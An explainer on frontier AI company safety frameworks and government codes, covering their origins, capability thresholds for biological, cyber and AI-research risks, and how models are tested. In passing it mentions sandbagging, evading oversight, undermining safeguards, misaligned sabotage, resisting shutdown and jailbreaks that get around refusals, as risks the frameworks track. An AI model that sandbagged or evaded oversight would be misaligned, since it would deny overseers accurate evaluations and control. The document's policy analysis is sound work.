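# Safety frameworks at AI companies and the government codes they are measured against

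## What are company safety frameworks, and where did they and the government codes come from?

A safety framework is a policy in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company explains how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In this literature, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

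The bar for "severe" is high. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) covered only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic left bias, misinformation and privacy to separate work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set nearly the same threshold for severity.

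Governments have written codes and laws on the same risks over roughly the same period as companies have written their frameworks, and each side has borrowed from the other.

### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. As *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes it, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

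The Carnegie Endowment's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

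Security belongs in the promise because refusals protect very little once a model's weights are stolen. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Even without a theft, users keep finding patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks") that get around refusals.

Most tests use an easier task than the one that worries people, so a poor result suggests that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good result shows only that it may be close. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

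By September 2024 three companies had published detailed policies along these lines. OpenAI and Anthropic tied specific safeguards to specific levels of danger. Google DeepMind identified the dangerous levels but left the choice of safeguards to case-by-case judgement, and said it intended to match the two in a later version.

Part of the appeal of this kind of framework was political. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, then called ARC Evals, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could support the same policy. If dangerous capabilities appear, development halts until protections catch up. If they never appear, developers have lost little beyond what they spent on testing. METR said this argument depends on the tests being accurate enough, and it conceded that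 nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. A test that misses a dangerous capability won't trigger the safeguards meant for it.

METR also saw a risk that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went ahead, which could leave the world worse off. Its original proposal therefore included an exception. In some scenarios, a developer could keep scaling past its own limits if it judged the risk from rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy measured a model's danger against a baseline such as search engines and textbooks, but excluded rival language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

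### The basic terms

In a statement on the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic compared AI to an imaginary car industry in which any new model might develop a dangerous ability, such as a rocket boost. A car maker in that industry is a convenient example for introducing the vocabulary.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the company says it will act. The car maker might pick a top speed of 300 kilometres an hour. The car meets that threshold if it can go that fast, even if nobody has yet tried. An AI company might pick the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A *risk threshold* limits how likely and how bad the harm can be, such as one fatal crash per billion kilometres. That is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure, because crashes depend on roads and drivers as well as on the car. The UK government's *Emerging processes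 for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives the example of a level of risk from cyberattacks or fraud that no model release should create.

A *safeguard* is anything that lowers the risk. Training an AI model to refuse harmful requests is a safeguard, like a speed limiter on a car, and so is protecting the model's weights, like locking the garage. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, such as the chance of a crash even when the speed limiter works.

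A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The car maker's engineers might use brake tests and crash tests to argue to the road authority that the car is safe on motorways, but that argument would not cover racetracks. A *system card* is the report that a company publishes with a model on its tests, safeguards and threshold findings.

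*Internal deployment* means use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before any public release or without one. It can still harm people outside the company, just as an employee driving a prototype car can hit a pedestrian. METR recognized this risk from the beginning. In its bioweapons example, a developer that could not stop users from getting help with a weapon would also have to withhold the model from its own staff.

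### The first policies and codes, 2023

Several leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Anthropic went further on 19 September by publishing version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It says it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. It credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice.

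The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, which Anthropic based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but none reliable enough to cause a catastrophe. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to write the tests for that level before it first trained a level 3 model. It also committed to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

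METR published its general proposal a week later, on 26 September. It said a good policy would cover five things: the capabilities that mark the limit of safe scaling, the protections in place, the tests that give early warning, the response if a model passes the limit, and how outsiders can check whether the company keeps its word. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Some readers worried that the proposal would seem to offer such policies in place of regulation, so METR revised the passage in October to say that it did not intend them as a substitute.

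The UK government then asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies before its November summit, and on 27 October it issued a companion list of nine emerging processes. The first item, "responsible capability scaling", has the same if-then structure as the company policies. The government said explicitly that the list was a point of reference, not policy that anyone had to enact. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the idea and described its own policy as protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting".

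Companies and governments borrowed from each other. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments partly in the spirit of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. The UK government drew its list from practices that some companies already followed and others that researchers had suggested. Later agreement between a company framework and a government text is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement than it may seem.

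In October 2023, the G7 also published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct (the G7 code), which lists eleven voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with the first version of its framework, marked "Beta". It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards. After safeguards, a model had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. OpenAI could therefore release a highly capable model if safeguards lowered its score enough. OpenAI pointed to others' responsible scaling policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt something similar.

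### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the same set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ten were North American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI and Cohere. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported four additions on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

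The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately mitigated it. They also promised to check whether a model had crossed a threshold and monitor how close it was. They would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they had chosen the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A company may define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

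Each signatory promised to have processes for further developing and deploying a model only if it assessed that residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation could keep the risk that low, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. Other commitments cover assessing risk across a model's life, setting internal roles and resources, and explaining how outsiders take part in the process, "if at all".

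The company sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, and the agreement includes no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. The same release presented the commitments as building on earlier ones, including the G7 code and the US pledges of 2023.

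Only some signatories kept their promise to publish a framework. In early 2025, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories. Seven had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Nvidia later published a framework, which brought METR's count to twelve by December 2025.

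### What the twelve frameworks have in common

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve policies and records which of nine elements each one contains.

| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
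| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Oversight of the policy's execution | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The gaps in the other frameworks matter most where they concern halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI signed the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks they cannot contain, yet METR found no conditions for halting development in their frameworks. The lack of capability thresholds at three companies is less of a problem, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold.

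A count like this shows whether a policy includes an element, but not how strict that element is. METR stressed that the policies differ substantially, and noted that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise domain-specific risks instead of focusing only on catastrophe. The policies also change quickly. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by June 2026 it listed version 3.1.

### Who writes each text, and whether it binds

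The documents in this history differ in their authors and in their legal force.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Examples | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework | None of its own; the company can revise it |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, usually with a government or industry body | Seoul commitments, White House commitments | None |
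| Government code | Governments or public bodies, often after consultation | G7 code, EU code | Voluntary, though a law may refer to it |
| Statute | A legislature | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Binding on the companies it covers |

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

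The kinds overlap in two places. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, companies may use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and a company that declines to sign must show equivalent compliance by other means. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so each company is legally bound by a document it wrote itself.

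## How do the frameworks define a dangerous level of capability?

Each framework draws a line past which the company promises to act, and the wording of that line decides when safeguards come in.

### Four kinds of threshold

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, compares four kinds of threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table gives an invented example of each kind of threshold, applied to a biological attack.

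| Kind | What it measures | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The computing power that went into training | Any model whose training took more than a set number of operations | Misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
| Risk | How likely and how bad the harm is | A one-in-a-million yearly chance that the model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people | Nobody can yet estimate the figure reliably |
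| Capability | What the model can do | The model can explain clearly how to make a lethal, contagious pathogen | Ignores the setting in which people use the model |
| Outcome | Whether the model would make a particular disaster possible | With the model's help, a small group without experts carries out an attack it could not otherwise have managed | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and to test |

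Developers know how much compute they used to train a model, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But better algorithms have made it possible to build dangerous systems with less compute than people once thought necessary. The Forum therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

Most companies chose capability as a compromise between compute and the probability of catastrophe. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute, and companies can test for it, whereas estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires data that nobody has. But danger also depends on who can use the model and for what. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen adds little danger if only vetted researchers can use it, and much more if anyone can download it.

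Most frameworks use two thresholds in sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum explained in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Once a model has that ability, the company uses an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to judge whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. Companies define the dangerous abilities in some detail, but they say much less about how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Google, for example, requires the remaining risk to be at "an acceptable level" and lists factors to consider, but gives no figure.

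### Which dangers get a threshold

The Forum listed four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. First, the model must add to the existing danger, not just replace a tool such as a search engine. Second, the harm could be severe and widespread. Third, there is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely. Fourth, the harm could arrive suddenly or be impossible to undo.

Each member's framework covers at least two of the three areas that the Forum described as an emerging consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes models that pursue aims their developers never intended and models that automate AI research.

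OpenAI uses similar criteria. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. A capability has to meet all five criteria, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Only measurability has no counterpart in the Forum's list, and requiring it leaves some serious risks without a threshold because they can't be measured.

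Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts less well understood dangers into "Research Categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming
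- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

Sandbagging is a danger that OpenAI cannot yet measure well, and it also weakens OpenAI's measurements of the dangers it tracks. A model that deliberately underperforms on a biology test could appear to be below a threshold that it has crossed.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four ratings in its first framework with two levels, High and Critical. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a system at either level, and also during development if the system is Critical.

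In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it does the laboratory work for such a threat without human intervention.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

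OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong engineering assistant.

What a High rating triggers depends on the category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on version 2, sets out the differences:

- **Biology and chemistry:** security controls, plus safeguards against misuse when people outside the company can use the model.
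- **Cybersecurity:** the same measures and, the post concludes, probably safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal deployment.
- **Self-improvement:** security controls only.

OpenAI had defined its most serious capability level, Critical, but according to the post, it had not yet specified how it would respond to capabilities at that level.

These definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the Critical level. Two weeks later, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the framework's April 2025 update. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

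### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic changed its policy five times between February and July 2026, and lists of frameworks have become outdated as a result. In June, for example, METR listed an older version even though version 3.3 had taken effect on 26 May. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy prescribed safeguards through AI Safety Levels. Anthropic now finds it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future capabilities and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. The thresholds appear in a table that pairs Anthropic's plans with more ambitious recommendations for the industry.

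Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The policy has no short names for them, but Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic called them weapons threat models 1 and 2 in its February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic publication on the dangers of its models.

CB-1 covers existing weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. According to the summary of a system card in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

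CB-2 covers new weapons and more capable attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes it as the point where a well-resourced team could use a model in place of extremely specialised experts.

Another threshold concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. The systems must also be plausibly able to carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Because this threshold depends on use as well as ability, a model could cross it without becoming more capable if a company gave it more access.

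The remaining threshold concerns AI that automates research. It covers fields in which sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
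2. AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

For the second case, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. It compares that rate with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or more compute, must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

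"Doubling" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input does not always bring twice the progress.

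### How Anthropic redefined two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the August 2026 Risk Report.

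Anthropic spells out what substitution means:

- The attackers are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes.
- With the model, they could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish.
- Without it, they would have to recruit one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists.
- The weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

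Anthropic explains the revision briefly in its record of policy changes, writing that it should "better track the threat model of concern". A reasonable argument for the revision is that a shortage of expertise may be what holds such a team back, and a model can save experts a lot of time without fixing that shortage. The new wording is also more precise, which gives outside biologists something specific to debate.

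But the new threshold is higher as well as clearer. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its models may give significant uplift (an improvement in the chance of completing a harmful task) to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, significant uplift would have been strong evidence that the models had met the threshold. The difference comes from the change in definition, not from better evidence about the models.

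Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research more often. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one level for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating progress. After the February 2026 rewrite, it revised the details in April to better reflect its "underlying intent", and again in July.

Under Anthropic's July change, the company has not crossed the threshold if AI progress is steady or slowing down, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic argued that the old trend might continue in that situation, as long as other factors slowed progress by as much as AI sped it up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems, but it admitted that this has "proven difficult to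 operationalize".

For example, suppose the fastest pace without AI help was 10 units of progress a year, and that without AI tools the pace would now have fallen to 4. If the tools keep it at 10, research is two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but Anthropic would still be well short of the threshold of 20.

This fits Anthropic's stated purpose, since steady progress is not a runaway process. However, a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold, and it would then have to worry about errors or sabotage in that research. The separate threshold for misaligned AI covers some of this danger.

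It is also hard to measure how much AI speeds up research, because as AI does more of the work, nobody can observe how fast research would go without it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considered its own research significantly faster because of Claude but not yet twice as fast, and that the company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements. The judgement therefore rests increasingly on Anthropic's estimates about its own work.

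### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google traces the most foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and then identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

Google has three such levels for misuse, covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is normally calculated by multiplying the probability of an event by its size, but Google gives no figure. The definition is therefore worded as a risk threshold, but in practice Google relies on capability tests and expert judgement.

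A model reaches Google's manipulation level, added in September 2025, if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. When Axios asked how Google was limiting the danger, a representative said the company had developed a new suite of tests, some of them with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

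OpenAI had done the opposite five months earlier. Its 2023 framework rated models on persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in 2025. It now relies on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google calls its manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The companies may agree that manipulation is harmful but disagree about whether anyone can define a catastrophic version of it.

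Google's two remaining Critical Capability Levels concern AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

These resemble Anthropic's two cases, but Anthropic specifies a doubling of progress, while Google does not define "substantially". A model reaches Google's automation level if it can replace any one team, whereas Anthropic's first case requires it to be able to replace the company's whole research staff. Google's acceleration level applies only after a model has sped up progress, so it gives little warning by itself. To compensate, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. It also uses evidence about its own pace of research, because it doubts that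 outsiders would put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does.

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This level can therefore apply without proof that the model is dangerous, whereas the CBRN levels require it to provide uplift.

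Google also recommends a level of security for each critical threshold, using the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. For the three misuse levels, it recommends "Security level 2+", which includes protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. Google chose these partly by weighing the danger against the drawbacks of stronger security. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences to help and thinks stronger security would harm innovation too much.

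### Meta's outcomes and xAI's test scores

Meta starts by identifying outcomes that it considers intolerable. It then writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them, and tests whether its own model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. A laboratory skill that helps thousands of legitimate biologists counts as dangerous only if it also supplies what an attacker lacks.

Defining danger by outcomes is more durable than listing abilities, because an outcome can stay the same while models and tests change. But the scenarios leave out disasters that nobody has imagined. The word "uniquely" also makes the threshold depend on other companies. If a rival has already released a model with the same ability, Meta's model may no longer count as unique, however dangerous it is.

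xAI relies on numbers and limits the scores that its models may get on particular tests. An outsider with access to the same test can check such a limit without arguing about the meaning of "significant". The score is useful only if the test resembles the dangerous task and the company has tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. METR found no commitment to such effort in xAI's framework. A score below the limit could therefore mean that the model is safe, or that the testing was weak.

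### Biological weapons, side by side

Company thresholds are most alike in biology. The Frontier Model Forum found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that the frameworks of all six members include some version of the idea that a model should count as dangerous if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The table shows how four companies apply this and related ideas. The triggers for Anthropic and Google come from their 2026 frameworks, and those for OpenAI and Meta are as the Forum recorded them in May 2025.

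| Company and level | Trigger | Assumed user | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model can "significantly help" people make or obtain, and use, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | People with basic technical backgrounds | Filters on dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users, tests for jailbreaks, security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise behind a novel weapon | A well-resourced team | Protections at least as strong as for CB-1 across more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
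| OpenAI, High | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Security controls, and misuse safeguards for external deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat by itself | An expert, or no human at all | Safeguards during development as well |
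| Google, Tracked | Uplift creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Actors with low to medium resources | Safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a review before external deployment |
| Google, Critical | Uplift leads to additional expected harm at severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | As above, plus a safety case and Security level 2+ |
| Meta | A group gains enough skill to succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Conditions for halting deployment and development |

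The same level name can mean different things at different companies, so a reader who sees a model rated "high" in biology needs to know which company's scale was used. In May 2025 Microsoft used "high" for a model that gives meaningful help to someone with a science education who wants to make a known weapon, much as OpenAI does. But it used "critical" for a model that significantly lowers the barriers for someone with low skill, which the other companies include in their lower thresholds.

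How much uplift a model provides also depends heavily on the assumed user. A model that explains standard techniques may provide a lot of uplift to a novice, who needs help with almost everything. An expert already knows those techniques and gains only from help with the most advanced work in the field. That is why most of these companies set separate thresholds for known and novel weapons.

The Forum pointed out that even a novice with excellent instructions from a model would still need laboratory facilities and dangerous materials to make a weapon. It therefore recommended using the shared threshold mainly as a signal to assess the risk further or add safeguards. Amazon's definition addresses part of this problem by requiring that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon.

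### Dangerous compared with what?

Companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared full access to a model with access to the online resources of 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. The baseline for its current threshold on novel weapons is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023, but its threshold for existing weapons has no stated baseline. Amazon and Meta compare their models with what is publicly available today.

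The choice of baseline matters more each year. If ten companies in turn each release a model slightly more helpful to attackers than the best one already available, every release adds little compared with current tools, but the tenth could be a large step up from what existed in 2021. The Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it, but could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on.

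Google combines the two. It defines its critical levels by comparison with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot change whether a model has reached one. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what already exists. If other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its release adds little risk.

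Anthropic's first policy excluded rival language models from the baseline. The current policy requires the company to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If the company relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also discuss competitors. The August 2026 Risk Report covers both kinds of risk, which thezvi (2026) welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Reporting both is better because readers can then see whether a model is safe or only no worse than its rivals.

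### The case for words and the case against them

Most of these thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. The main argument for this is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities of harm well. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure because they have accident records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have few relevant incidents to count, and their models may fail in new ways. They also have to predict how attackers and the rest of society would respond. When companies do use figures for risk, the Forum says, the figures often come from expert opinion rather than historical data. Choosing an acceptable probability of mass death would also be a political decision, and the Forum thinks companies should not make it alone.

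A written description of a dangerous capability also stays useful longer than a fixed test. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, explaining that such tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious about harmless models. Its most accurate tests were also changing frequently.

The objection to thresholds written in prose is that a company can interpret them to suit itself, and the companies concede part of this. The Forum acknowledged that terms such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to use their own judgement, which makes it difficult to compare companies. Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic accepts that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would ultimately like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

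The frameworks share no standard definition of "severe" harm. In its 2025 account of catastrophic potential, the Forum mentioned tens of billions of dollars in damage, about a tenth of the figure Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2023, and said the industry has no standard figure. Google defines neither "severe" nor "significant" harm in its glossary. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves specific legal definitions, such as California's, to separate compliance documents. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels, but its biology threshold became less concrete in one respect, replacing "mass casualty event" with harm at "severe scale".

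The objection is strong, but adding numbers would not be enough to answer it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes several numbers, and applying them still requires guessing how fast research would have gone without AI. Its threshold for novel weapons has fewer numbers, yet whether a model has reached it is easier to dispute on the facts, because it specifies the team, the task, the missing expertise and the scale of the harm. Companies could make their other thresholds clearer in the same way without claiming to know the probability of an attack.

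Clearer wording would still leave borderline cases. OpenAI faced one with *ChatGPT agent*, a system that could act on a user's behalf. It had no definitive evidence that the system could "meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, but it decided that doubt was enough reason to treat the launch as High and activate the safeguards.

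## How does a company establish whether a model has crossed a threshold?

No company can hand a model to volunteers, ask them to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed. Companies test their models on safer or easier tasks and then judge whether the results mean that a model has crossed a threshold. The full process has six steps:

1. Describe the threat: who might cause the harm, and what stands in their way.
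2. Choose proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the harmful activity.
3. Draw out the model's best performance on those tasks.
4. Compare the results with what people can do without the model.
5. Ask experts to weigh all the evidence.
6. Write down a finding and the reasons for it.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

A company describes the threat first because a model's help is dangerous only where an attacker needs it. In an invented example, an attack has three stages, and a novice working alone has a 90% chance of getting through the first, 10% through the second and 50% through the third, so the chance of completing all three is 4.5% (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5). A model that makes success at the first stage certain raises the total only to 5%, while one that doubles the chance at the second raises it to 9%. This is why testers concentrate on bottlenecks, the stages at which most attackers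 would fail.

For biology, the Frontier Model Forum lists five abilities to test: producing or assessing ideas for a threat, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping with design and formulation, helping with release, and doing biological research autonomously. It recommends considering them together. A model that is weak at one stage can still be dangerous if its users can manage that stage without it.

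Some proxy tasks test a harmless version of a worrying skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists two automated tests relevant to novel weapons. In one, the model designs RNA sequences. In the other, it predicts how well altered shells of AAV, a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, would package their genetic material.

The Forum describes several kinds of test, which answer different questions.

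| Kind of test | What testers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or sample lab task | Give the model a fixed set of problems | Whether the model has the knowledge or skill | Whether a person could make use of it |
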